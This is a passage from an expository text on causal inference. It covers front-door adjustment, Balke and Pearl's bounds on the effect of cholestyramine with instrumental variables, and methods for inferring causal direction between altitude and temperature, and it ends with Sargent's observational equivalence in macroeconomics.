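- Among people with the same smoking status, no common cause links tar and cancer.

The second assumption makes the effect of smoking on tar equal to the plain conditional probability, P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). The third allows us to find the effect of tar on cancer by adjusting for smoking, P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′). Because smoking acts only through tar, we can combine the two:

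P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

As an invented example, suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. Their risks of cancer are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1% | 5% |
| Smokers | 3% | 11% |

Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a risk of 2% under do(no tar) and 8% under do(tar). If everyone smoked, the risk would be 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%. If nobody did, it would be 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%. In the raw data, smokers have a risk of 9.4% and non-smokers 1.4%, so in this example smoking causes a little over half the difference. If Fisher's genotype explained the whole difference, tar would not change the risk within either row, and the formula would give an effect of zero.

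For actual smoking, each assumption is doubtful. Cigarette smoke contains harmful gases as well as tar, so smoking can cause cancer by other routes. Genes may also affect how much tar a smoker absorbs. According to the Harvard School of Public Health report, carriers of the chromosome 15 variants extract more nicotine and toxins, which would make the genotype a common cause of smoking and tar. Polluted air could leave tar in the lungs and also cause cancer in other ways. Fisher noted that people in towns had considerably more lung cancer than country people who smoked the same amount.

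The formula also needs data on smokers without tar and non-smokers with it. If nearly all smokers have tar, the estimate for smokers without it depends on a few unusual people. When these assumptions fail, an analyst may still be able to calculate a range for the effect, as in the cholestyramine trial.

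## The cholestyramine trial and bounds on an effect

The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial tested whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease. Researchers enrolled 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol but no symptoms, assigned each at random to the drug cholestyramine or a placebo, and followed them for seven to ten years. Fisher's objection about smokers does not apply to the assignment, because a genotype cannot influence a random draw. But the men themselves decided how much of the drug to take.

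Many of the men assigned cholestyramine took little of it. Compliance was 50.8% in the drug group and 67.3% in the placebo group, a difference that *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* (1994) attributes to side effects. Compliance was also correlated with other things that affect cholesterol. Even in the placebo group, men who took more of their doses had larger falls in cholesterol, perhaps because they also kept more closely to the diet offered to everyone in the trial. A comparison of men who took the drug with men who didn't would therefore be confounded.

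In the 1990s Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl analysed the records of 337 of the men. They counted a man as treated (X = 1) if he was in the drug group and took more than about half the full dose, and as improved (Y = 1) if his cholesterol fell by at least 28 points. Z is the assignment, 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo. These were the proportions in each group:

| | Untreated, not improved | Untreated, improved | Treated, not improved | Treated, improved |
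|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (Z = 0) | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug (Z = 1) | 0.315 | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.473 |

In the drug group 54.6% of men improved, compared with 8.1% in the placebo group. Because assignment was random, the difference of 0.465 is the effect of prescribing the drug. The effect of taking it, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), is not identifiable, because the data do not show how the 38.8% of men who took little of the drug would have responded to more of it. *A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance* (Chickering and Pearl, 1996) points out that even an infinite number of patients would not be enough to determine this effect. The data do confine it to a range, and finding that range is called partial identification.

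### Bounds without assumptions

James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990 showed that even passive data limit an effect. In the exercise survey, half the people exercise, 80% of them sleep well, and 20% of the others do. Let u be the unknown share of non-exercisers who would sleep well if they exercised, and v the unknown share of exercisers who would sleep well if they didn't. Then

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5u
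P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5v.

The effect is the difference, 0.3 + 0.5(u − v). Since u and v can each be anything from 0 to 1, the effect lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The three models of the survey gave effects of 0.6, 0 and 0, all of which are within this range.

The interval has width 1 for any table of two yes-or-no variables, because the unknowns u and v have weights P(X=0) and P(X=1), which add up to 1. Without data the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the survey halves the range.

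The interval also always contains zero. Its upper end is the share of people for whom X and Y are equal, here 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Its lower end is minus the share for whom they differ, here −(0.1 + 0.1) = −0.2. So a survey of two such variables can never show by itself whether the effect is positive or negative.

### Random assignment as an instrument

The trial has an advantage over the survey because Z is random. A variable like Z is an instrument, or instrumental variable, for the effect of X on Y if it meets three conditions:

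- It shares no common cause with X or Y, which randomisation ensures.
- It affects Y only through X. This is the exclusion restriction, and a placebo makes it more plausible because the men don't know which group they are in.
- It affects X.

Economists often divide the effect of the instrument on Y by its effect on X, which here gives 0.465 / 0.612 = 0.76. This ratio equals the effect of taking the drug if the drug works equally well for everyone. That assumption may be false, because men who stop taking a drug may be the ones it suits least.

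Without that assumption, we can still calculate most of the effect. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is simply 0.081. In the drug group, 47.3% of the men took the drug and improved. If θ is the unknown share of the remaining 38.8% who would have improved if they had taken it, then

effect = (0.473 + 0.388θ) − 0.081 = 0.392 + 0.388θ.

As θ ranges from 0 to 1, the effect ranges from 0.392 to 0.780. So if all the men took the drug, the proportion who improve would rise by at least 39 percentage points. The width of the interval is the share of men in the drug group who didn't comply.

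Balke and Pearl treated the sample proportions as exact. If the 337 men were divided about equally between the groups, the lower bound on the effect has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a cautious reader might put that bound nearer 0.3.

### Sixteen types of patient

The calculation was easy because nobody in the placebo group could get cholestyramine. Balke and Pearl's method also covers the many trials in which people in either group can obtain the treatment or refuse it.

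A hidden cause could be anything from a man's genes to his working hours, but it matters to the model in only two ways. It determines which treatment he would take under each assignment, and whether he would improve under each treatment. Richardson and Robins (2010), in *Analysis of the Binary Instrumental Variable Model*, set out the possibilities:

| Compliance type | Treatment taken if Z = 0 | Treatment taken if Z = 1 |
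|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | 0 | 0 |
| Complier | 0 | 1 |
| Defier | 1 | 0 |
| Always-taker | 1 | 1 |

There are likewise four response types. Some patients improve with or without the treatment, some don't improve either way, some improve only with it (it helps them), and some improve only without it (it hurts them). Combining the two classifications gives 16 types. However complicated the hidden causes are, they affect the data and the average effect only through the shares of patients in these 16 types.

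Each proportion in the data is a sum of four shares. For example, the treated and improved patients in the group with Z = 1 are the compliers and always-takers whom the treatment helps or who improve in any case. Randomisation makes the shares the same in both groups. The average effect is the total share of patients helped minus the total share hurt. Finding the smallest and largest effects that fit the data is therefore a linear programme, the problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The 16 unknown shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the data fix only six independent numbers.

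Software can solve the programme for any particular trial. Balke and Pearl also solved it in general, and found that the lower bound is always the largest of eight expressions in the observed proportions and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. For the cholestyramine data, the expressions that decide the answer are

lower bound = P(Y=1, X=1 | Z=1) + P(Y=0, X=0 | Z=0) − 1 = 0.473 + 0.919 − 1 = 0.392
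upper bound = 1 − P(Y=0, X=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1, X=0 | Z=0) = 1 − 0.139 − 0.081 = 0.780.

Robins and Manski had already derived four of the eight expressions on each side, including these two, so the linear programme doesn't tighten the bounds in this trial, though it can make them much tighter in others. In a hypothetical trial of Balke and Pearl's, 45% of the group with Z = 0 take the treatment and none of them improve, while 55% of the group with Z = 1 take it and all of them improve. None of the untreated people in either group improve. The older expressions put the effect between 0.10 and 0.55, but the linear programme gives exactly 0.55.

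We can check this answer by reasoning about the types. An always-taker would have the same outcome in both groups, but treated patients never improve in one group and always improve in the other, so there are no always-takers. The 45% must then be defiers and the 55% compliers. Together they account for all the patients, so there are no never-takers either. The treatment helps all the compliers and makes no difference to the defiers. The effect is identifiable even though the assignment changes the treatment rate by only ten percentage points.

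### Two models at the ends of the interval

The cholestyramine data leave no room for defiers or always-takers, which leaves eight types. These two models fit the table of proportions exactly:

| Type | Share in the pessimistic model | Share in the optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Complier, improves only with the drug | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Complier, always improves | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Complier, never improves | 0.139 | 0.139 |
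| Never-taker, improves only without the drug | 0.073 | 0 |
| Never-taker, never improves | 0.315 | 0 |
| Never-taker, improves only with the drug | 0 | 0.315 |
| Never-taker, always improves | 0 | 0.073 |
| **Average effect** | **0.392** | **0.780** |

In both models, 7.3% of the drug group are never-takers who improve without the drug. The drug would have prevented their improvement in the pessimistic model, but they would have improved on it too in the optimistic model. The trial provides no evidence either way, because never-takers by definition don't take the drug in either group. If every man were made to take the drug, 47.3% would improve in the pessimistic model and 86.1% in the optimistic model.

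### Data that refute an instrument

The conditions for an instrument are causal assumptions, and researchers working with linear models generally supposed that no data could test them. Pearl found that some data can refute them when the variables are discrete. Suppose that in a trial, 70% of the placebo group are untreated and don't improve, while 60% of the drug group are untreated and do improve. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, and these percentages add up to 130%, so at least 30% of patients would go untreated under either assignment but improve only if assigned to the drug. Either the assignment affects the outcome by some route other than the treatment, or the randomisation has failed.

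The general rule is that, for x = 0 and for x = 1,

P(Y=0, X=x | Z=0) + P(Y=1, X=x | Z=1) ≤ 1,

and the same must hold with the two values of Y exchanged. For binary variables, any data that satisfy these four inequalities fit some model with a valid instrument. Passing the test doesn't show that the instrument is valid. Richardson and Robins prove that the inequalities can detect a direct effect of the assignment on never-takers or always-takers, but not one on compliers or defiers.

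The cholestyramine data pass, but one of the sums is 0.919 + 0.073 = 0.992. With about 170 men in each group, one or two more improvements among the untreated men in the drug group would have pushed it over 1. Taken at face value, the data also imply that 19% of never-takers improve without the drug, compared with about 1% of compliers. More likely, some of the men counted as untreated took a smaller dose and improved because of it. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* found that the drop in cholesterol among non-compliers in the drug group was 35.2% of the drop among compliers.

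If small doses work, the assignment affects the outcome of men with X = 0, which breaks the exclusion restriction. The interval from 0.392 to 0.780 is still valid if we interpret it as comparing a substantial dose for everyone with no drug at all, because its calculation used the outcomes of the men who took a substantial dose and the placebo group, but not those of the other men in the drug group. The ratio of 0.76 may be wrong, because it assumes that the whole difference between the groups comes from the compliers, and part of it may come from the men who took small doses.

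### What monotonicity adds

Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers. It holds in the cholestyramine trial because the placebo group had no access to the drug. Elsewhere it is often plausible, although some people might refuse a treatment just because someone told them to take it.

Under monotonicity, the ratio that economists use equals the average effect among compliers, sometimes called the local average treatment effect, even if the drug works better for some people than for others. If the men with X = 0 had really taken nothing, the drug would raise a complier's chance of improvement by 0.76.

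Monotonicity does not narrow the interval for the whole population. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) shows why. Without defiers, the data determine the size of each compliance group, the effect among compliers, the untreated outcomes of never-takers and the treated outcomes of always-takers. The only unknowns are the outcomes never-takers would have if treated and always-takers would have if untreated. Setting these to their most extreme values gives Balke and Pearl's bounds. When the data are compatible with monotonicity, a population with no defiers can always reach those extremes.

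*Partial Identification under Imperfect Compliance via Cross-World Correlation Restriction* (2026) narrows the interval with a different assumption, a limit on the correlation between the treatment a person would take under one assignment and the treatment they would take under the other. Monotonicity corresponds to the highest correlation that the data allow, and gives the widest bounds. A lower correlation means more compliers and defiers and fewer people who would take the same treatment under either assignment, about whom the data provide the least information. Nobody observes both choices of the same person, so the limit has to come from outside the data.

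An assumption about how patients respond to the drug can narrow the bounds more. If cholestyramine never prevents an improvement that would have happened without it, the pessimistic model is impossible and the lower bound rises from 0.392 to 0.465.

### Other graphs, outcomes and data

Later researchers extended the method beyond one binary instrument, treatment and outcome. *Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental Variable Model* (Richardson and Robins, 2024) proves results for an instrument with any number of values, such as several strengths of encouragement. The R package *bpbounds* calculates bounds for instruments with two or three values. It also handles cases where one study measured the instrument and the treatment, and another measured the instrument and the outcome.

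Guilherme Duarte and co-authors automated the calculation in 2023 for general causal graphs of discrete variables. Their program takes a graph, the available data and any further assumptions, and searches for the smallest and largest effects consistent with these inputs. When a graph contains several independent hidden causes, the probability of a combination of types is a product of shares, so the constraints are polynomial instead of linear. These problems can take a very long time to solve, but the program maintains outer bounds that are valid even if the user stops it early.

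Turning cholesterol into a yes-or-no variable also discards information, since a fall of 27 points counts the same as no fall. In *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, Zhang and Bareinboim derive bounds that don't require a discrete outcome. Any such bound on an average effect needs some limit on the outcome's values. Otherwise the never-takers' average cholesterol under the drug could be any number, and so could the average effect.

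Background information about patients can narrow an interval without any new causal assumption. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* describes how to do this by applying the formulas within groups of similar patients and then averaging the results. Suppose younger and older men each make up half the population, and two of the lower-bound expressions equal 0.3 and 0.1 for younger men and 0.1 and 0.3 for older men. Averaging each expression across the groups first gives 0.2 for both, so the lower bound is 0.2. Taking the larger value in each group before averaging raises the lower bound to 0.3.

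In finite samples, random error can change which expression is largest, so ordinary confidence intervals for the maximum may be wrong. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation that gets closer to it as the sample grows. The resulting estimates are approximately normal in large samples, even when two expressions are tied.

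*IV-ICL* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, in which a trained model takes a whole data set as input and estimates a probability distribution for the effect. It uses Balke and Pearl's formulas only to check the answers on artificial data. Thirty years earlier, Chickering and Pearl had built a Bayesian program for clinicians that combined trial data with the investigator's prior beliefs about the sizes of the patient groups. The extra detail that a distribution gives over an interval comes from the prior. If every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, the expected effect of cholestyramine is 0.586, and a larger trial with the same proportions would not change that figure.

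### Deciding with an interval

Bounds are often wide. Richardson and Robins analyse a study of 2,861 patients in which some doctors received a card asking them to remind patients about flu vaccination. The card raised the vaccination rate from 19% to 31%. From these data, we can conclude only that the effect of vaccination on the probability of staying out of hospital is between −0.64 and 0.24. At the lower bound, every never-taker (a patient who would go unvaccinated whether or not their doctor received the card) would end up in hospital if vaccinated.

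Critics object that such extremes are not worth considering. Richardson and Robins answer that their analysis lets researchers replace them with whatever range they can defend, and so carry out a sensitivity analysis, as Cornfield did for smoking. For cholestyramine, the only unknown is θ:

| Assumption about never-takers | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|
| None would improve on the drug | 0.392 |
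| The drug would make no difference to them | 0.465 |
| They would improve on it as often as compliers do | 0.692 |
| All would improve on it | 0.780 |

Readers who find the first and last rows absurd can use the interval from 0.465 to 0.692, and other readers can see which assumption narrowed it. Siddique (2014), in *Randomized control trials in an imperfect world*, also argues that bounds recover useful information from trials with poor compliance. In this trial, even the widest interval shows that the drug lowers cholesterol.

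Whether to use the drug also depends on its price and side effects. Let c be the smallest effect that would justify giving the drug to everyone. Whatever θ is, the drug is worth giving if c is below 0.392 and not worth giving if c is above 0.780. If c is 0.5, the data don't settle the question, and the decision-maker needs a rule for choosing without knowing θ.

One such rule is minimax regret, which Manski has applied to decisions of this kind. Regret is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best one, and the rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. With c = 0.5, the maximum regret is 0.5 − 0.392 = 0.108 for giving the drug and 0.780 − 0.5 = 0.280 for withholding it. The rule therefore selects giving the drug, as it does whenever c is below the midpoint of the interval, 0.586. Maximin, a more cautious rule, compares only the worst outcomes and leads to withholding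 the drug, because the drug's guaranteed effect of 0.392 is less than 0.5.

Under minimax regret, the best choice can also be to treat only some of the patients. If a randomly chosen 72% receive the drug, the largest possible regret falls to 0.078, which is the regret at either end of the interval. Dividing patients this way would produce more data, but many doctors would object to treating identical patients differently.

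Both rules still require a believable interval. With the flu data, vaccination would fail the minimax-regret rule even if it were free and painless, because the possible loss of 0.64 exceeds the possible gain of 0.24. If we assume the vaccine never causes a hospital stay, the interval shrinks to between 0.015 and 0.24, and the free vaccine passes both rules.

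## Altitude and temperature, or which of two variables is the cause

Weather stations at high altitudes tend to record low temperatures. We know that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse, but an analyst given the measurements as two unlabelled columns would not. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use this example to ask whether an analyst can identify the cause from the numbers alone. The two models make different predictions about interventions. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, point out that lifting a city into the air would change its temperature, but turning on the heating in every house would not change its altitude.

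Independence tests cannot show which of altitude and temperature is the cause, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent. Even the full joint distribution doesn't settle the direction without further assumptions, because each variable can be written as a function of the other and independent noise. Let E be a station's temperature rank among all stations at the same altitude, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is uniformly distributed at every altitude, so it is independent of altitude, and altitude and E together determine the temperature. Ranking stations by altitude among those at the same temperature gives the noise term for the opposite direction.

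To choose a direction, the analyst has to restrict the function, the noise or both. Nearly all the methods in this section also assume that the two variables have no latent confounder and don't affect each other in a loop.

### Straight lines and non-Gaussian noise

In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and co-authors showed that linear equations reveal the causal direction if the noise is not normally distributed (non-Gaussian). Their model is known as LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model". As an invented example, suppose that the stations' altitudes are spread evenly between 0 and 2 km, and that

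temperature := 14 − 6 × altitude + noise,

where temperature is in °C and the noise is spread evenly between −3 and 3. If we regress temperature on altitude, the residual is just the noise, which has the same range at every altitude. The regression in the other direction gives altitude = 1 − (2/15)(temperature − 8), and its residuals do depend on the input:

| Temperature (°C) | Possible altitudes (km) | Residual (km) |
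|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.2 |

These residuals are uncorrelated with temperature, as least-squares residuals always are, but they are not independent of it. A station at 8 °C could be at any altitude within a 1 km range, while a station at 17 °C must be at sea level. A linear model with independent noise therefore fits only in the direction from altitude to temperature.

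Now replace both uniform distributions with normal ones that have the same means and variances. The two regression lines stay the same, but jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The residual altitude now has a standard deviation of 0.26 km at every temperature, so the reversed model,

altitude := 1 − (2/15)(temperature − 8) + noise,

fits the data exactly as well as the true one. It predicts that warming a station by 7.5 °C would lower it by 1 km.

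A theorem by Darmois and Skitovich implies that a linear model can be reversed like this only if both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. Real altitudes may well not be Gaussian, for example if most stations are in lowlands and a few are on mountains. To find the direction in that case, the analyst has to use a method that draws on more than means, variances and correlations. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela, 2025) cites a result by Schultheiss and Bühlmann that programs that fit linear equations and score graphs by a Gaussian likelihood can find only the equivalence class, even when the true noise is not Gaussian.

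### Curves with additive noise

Patrik Hoyer and co-authors showed that a curved relationship can also reveal the direction, even with Gaussian noise. Their additive noise model is

effect := f(cause) + noise,

where f can be any function and the noise is independent of the cause. Changing the cause then shifts the distribution of the effect up or down without changing its shape. In the other direction, the shape usually does change. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with Y := tanh(X) + noise, where X and the noise are normal and tanh is an S-shaped curve. When Y is 0, the distribution of X is symmetrical, but at larger values of Y it becomes lopsided.

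Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen proved in 2009 that every additive noise model that can be reversed belongs to one of five classes, of which the linear Gaussian model is the best known. None of these classes applies if f takes the same value at two different inputs. Temperature roughly fits this description as a function of latitude, since it falls from the equator towards both poles. A given temperature therefore leaves two clusters of possible latitudes, one in each hemisphere, which are further apart at lower temperatures.

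The analyst fits a curve in each direction, measures how strongly the residuals depend on the input, and takes the direction with the weaker dependence as causal. Mooij and colleagues proved that one version of this method identifies the causal direction with enough data if an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction and that direction is the causal one. The second condition is an empirical assumption. Temperature could cause altitude and still produce a distribution that fits an additive noise model from altitude to temperature, but only if the distribution of temperature and the mechanism by which it caused altitude happened to match in a special way.

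The method can fail badly when the noise is not additive. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran RESIT, which tests residuals for independence, on several simulated collections of 100 cause-effect pairs. It got every pair right when the noise was added to the effect. When the noise multiplied the effect instead, it got one pair right out of 100, while random guessing would get about 50.

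### Independence of cause and mechanism

A more general assumption, called the principle of independent mechanisms, is that knowing one of the two factors of the joint distribution gives no information about the other. Here, P(altitude) depends on where people put weather stations, while P(temperature | altitude) depends on the physics of the atmosphere.

Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, give the example of a solar cell. Moving the cell into the shade changes how much radiation it receives without changing how it turns radiation into power, and installing a more efficient cell does the reverse. It is hard to think of an action that changes P(power) without also changing P(radiation | power).

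Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf expressed this principle in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. For a probability distribution, the program must calculate the probabilities to any requested precision. Two objects share algorithmic information if the shortest program that produces both is shorter than the shortest programs for each combined. Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that P(cause) and P(effect | cause) share no algorithmic information.

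It follows that the causal factorisation has the shorter description. P(cause) and P(effect | cause) together determine the joint distribution, and because they share no information, its shortest description is as long as their two descriptions combined. P(effect) and P(cause | effect) also determine the joint distribution, so their combined descriptions cannot be shorter than that. Therefore

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)),

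up to a constant that does not depend on the distributions.

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) illustrates the idea with a yes-or-no variable and a continuous one. To add numbers to this example, suppose that a fair coin toss decides each night whether a greenhouse heater is on. The temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C, around a mean of 20 °C with the heater on and 10 °C with it off. The description from heater to temperature is simple, consisting of a fair coin and a bell curve that shifts by 10 °C.

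In the other direction, P(temperature) has two peaks, and the probability that the heater is on at temperature y is

1 / (1 + e^(−2.5(y − 15))).

This curve passes through one half at 15 °C, midway between the peaks, and its steepness of 2.5 follows from the peaks' width and the distance between them. So P(temperature) almost completely determines P(heater | temperature). If the temperature controlled the heater, there would be no reason for these two distributions to match in this way. Janzing and Schölkopf add that a model in which temperature controls the heater also leaves the two peaks unexplained.

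### Why compressing the data is not enough

It might seem easier to compress the two columns of data in each order and see which order takes fewer bits. With ideal compression, this cannot work, because algorithmic information is symmetric. If x and y are the two columns, and x\* and y\* are the shortest programs that produce them, then

K(x) + K(y | x\*) = K(y) + K(x | y\*),

up to a constant. Both sums are the length of the shortest program for the two columns together.

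The same is true of codes based on probabilities. An outcome of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. If the analyst knows the true distribution, the pair (x, y) therefore takes about −log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(y | x) bits when x is recorded first, and −log₂ P(y) − log₂ P(x | y) bits when y is recorded first. Both sums equal −log₂ P(x, y).

In the example with uniform noise, the asymmetry appears as a difference in description length. Apart from a constant that depends on the precision, recording a station's altitude and then its residual temperature takes 3.58 bits on average. Recording its temperature and then its residual altitude takes 3.98 bits if the same code for the residual is used at every temperature. A code that adjusted to the range of altitudes possible at each temperature would also need only 3.58 bits, but describing the adjustment would make the code itself longer.

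The rule must therefore compare descriptions of the distributions. Marx and Vreeken show how this relates to practical methods that encode both a model and the data. The expected total length from X to Y is

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(X, Y),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the joint distribution, the average number of bits needed to record the data. The total from Y to X contains the same entropy term, so it cancels when the two are compared.

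### Codes that disagree

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use the minimum description length (MDL) principle. They choose a class of models and look for the model M that minimises L(M) + L(data | M), the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data using the model. Budhathoki and Vreeken note that L(M) depends on how the model is encoded, "introducing arbitrariness in the process". Their method uses a code whose length depends only on the data and the class of models. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the analyst still has to choose the class.

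These choices can reverse the answer. One method, Information Geometric Causal Inference (IGCI), assumes that the effect is an invertible function of the cause with little or no noise. If the density of the cause is unrelated to the slope of the function, the effect's values concentrate where the function is flat, which makes their distribution more irregular than the cause's. IGCI therefore picks as the cause the variable whose distribution is closer to a simple reference distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian.

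Suppose X is uniform, Y has a triangular distribution with its peak in the middle, and each is an increasing function of the other. With a uniform reference, IGCI scales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and takes the one with the higher entropy as the cause. With a Gaussian reference, it scales both to variance 1 instead.

| Reference | Entropy of X (bits) | Entropy of Y (bits) | Inferred direction |
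|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | −0.28 | X → Y |
| Gaussian | 1.79 | 2.01 | Y → X |

The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, and only the comparison within each row matters. Mooij and colleagues say that choosing the reference is difficult, and that the problem is not well defined without one.

Disagreements like this are common in tests. Tran and colleagues ran two versions of a program called SLOPPY, which fits curves and adds a penalty for each parameter. With the 1,000 samples used for each pair, one version's penalty (BIC) was about 3.5 times the other's (AIC). On the 100 simulated pairs with multiplicative noise, the BIC version picked the correct cause in 96 and the AIC version in 4, so they must have chosen opposite directions for at least 92 pairs. The AIC version did better on the real data described below.

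Nikolaou and Sechidis (2020), in *Inferring Causal Direction from Observational Data*, measured simplicity with decision trees, which predict one variable through a series of yes-or-no tests on the other. On simulated continuous data, trees that predicted the effect from the cause were shallower on average than trees for the reverse direction (a depth of 12.9 compared with 14.3), but they had more nodes (199 compared with 188). The number of nodes therefore favoured the wrong direction, although on discrete data both measures had favoured the true one. Nikolaou and Sechidis conclude that for continuous data the rule based on the number of nodes "must be flipped", but an analyst could learn this only from cases where the causal direction was already known.

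### Whether to trust the rule

The main argument for the rule is that a natural mechanism doesn't adapt to its inputs. The atmosphere cools with height the same way wherever people build weather stations. Janzing and Schölkopf also present the rule as an application of Occam's razor and connect it to the usual defence of faithfulness, which assumes that each mechanism is set independently of the others.

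The rule is open to similar objections because people and other living things often adjust causes and mechanisms to one another. A doctor who knows how patients respond to a drug chooses doses to suit, so the distribution of doses contains information about the response. Altitude and temperature could raise the same problem if the data came from cities instead of weather stations. Many large tropical cities are in the highlands, where it is cooler, so latitude would be a common cause of altitude and temperature in a worldwide sample. Marx and Vreeken avoid this by considering cities in a single climate zone.

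A more technical weakness is that the constant in the inequality depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for two-peaked distributions, for example, would shorten the description of the greenhouse data that runs from temperature to heater. The constant hardly matters for very complicated distributions, but for two variables with a simple relationship it could easily be larger than the difference the analyst wants to measure. In the linear Gaussian case there may be no difference to measure, since both directions need the same number of parameters.

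Experiments give the rule some support. Tran and colleagues' method, COMIC, uses a small neural network to predict one variable from the other, and counts the bits needed to describe both the network and the data. When they left out the bits for the network, accuracy fell substantially on the more difficult collections, including real data.

### Results on real pairs

To test these methods on real data, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. They chose pairs whose causal direction was reasonably clear from other knowledge, as with altitude and temperature. One of the best methods overall, an additive-noise method, was right for 63 ± 10% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Mooij and colleagues say they would need more data to draw statistically significant conclusions.

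The collection, often called the Tübingen pairs, has since grown to 108, and most recent studies use the 99 pairs in which both variables are single continuous numbers. Two papers from 2025 report these accuracies:

| Method | Tran and colleagues | Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela |
|---|---|---|
| COMIC | 87% | not tested |
| QCCD | 77% | 77% |
| LCUBE | not tested | 72% |
| SLOPPY | 71% (AIC) or 61% (BIC) | 76% |
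| IGCI (uniform reference) | 68% | 68% |
| RESIT | 62% | 57% |

LCUBE, Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela's own method, compares the description lengths of smooth curves. It assumes low noise, and its theory does not favor either direction when the relationship is linear. They also report a score of 87% for LCUBE, but on a different measure, which gives more weight to the pairs about which the method is most confident.

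COMIC's 87% is a clear improvement on 63%, but the exact figure is uncertain. Tran and colleagues give no error bars because repeated runs gave much the same results. That doesn't show how much the accuracy would change with different pairs. Many of the pairs come from the same data sets and are closely related, so the studies give them less weight. If the pairs amount to about 40 independent cases, the standard error is roughly 5 percentage points.

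The result also depends on the design of the network. COMIC scored 87% with 20 or 50 units in its hidden layer, 78% with 100, and 64% with 500. Using different codes for the presumed cause gave accuracies from 80% to 91%. The pairs have also been public for more than ten years, so researchers can tune their methods to them, even unintentionally.

A high score also does not show that a method can detect a latent confounder, because every pair in the benchmark has a correct direction and the methods only have to choose between two directions. Mooij and colleagues found that some methods still did reasonably well on simulated causal pairs with a confounder, but they do not claim that these methods can tell a causal effect from a dependence produced entirely by a common cause.

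### Variance as a giveaway in simulations

Simulated pairs are easier to produce in large numbers, but the way they are simulated can reveal which variable is the cause. As in the wet pavement case, an effect has a larger variance than its cause in a linear model with equal noise variances. In a chain of such equations, the variance tends to grow from each variable to the next. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in 2021 that sorting variables by their variance could match leading methods for learning causal graphs on standard simulated data. When they rescaled all the variables to the same variance, those methods did much worse.

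The variance of real data depends on the units of measurement. In the example with uniform noise, temperature has a variance of 15 and altitude has a variance of 1/3 if we measure it in kilometres, so sorting by variance correctly identifies altitude as the cause. If we measure altitude in metres, its variance is about 333,000, and the same rule identifies temperature as the cause. Tran and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling both variables before they compare the two directions.

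## Money and output under one policy rule and another

Economists in the 1970s disagreed about whether a central bank could steady the economy by adjusting the money supply. In one theory, extra money raises output whether or not people expect it. In the other, only unexpected money does, because people who foresee an increase raise their prices and wages in advance. Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, proved that the two theories can fit the same history equally well.

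The restrictions that helped with altitude and temperature don't help here, because both theories lead to the same equation with the same noise. A change in the bank's policy can distinguish the theories, but only if other things stay the same.

### Two theories of one history

Let y(t) be output in quarter t and m(t) the money supply, both as deviations from trend. In the surprise theory,

y(t) = λy(t−1) + β(m(t) − expected m(t)) + u(t),

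where u(t) stands for all other influences. The bank follows the rule

m(t) = g·y(t−1) + ε(t),

where nobody can predict ε(t). People who know the rule and last quarter's output expect m(t) to be g·y(t−1). Economists call this assumption rational expectations: people's forecasts match the process that actually produces the variable. Substituting the forecast into the first equation gives

y(t) = (λ − βg)y(t−1) + βm(t) + u(t).

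This is the equation of the rival theory, in which money itself affects output. If λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the coefficient of last quarter's output is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the money theory reads

y(t) = 0.6y(t−1) + 0.5m(t) + u(t).

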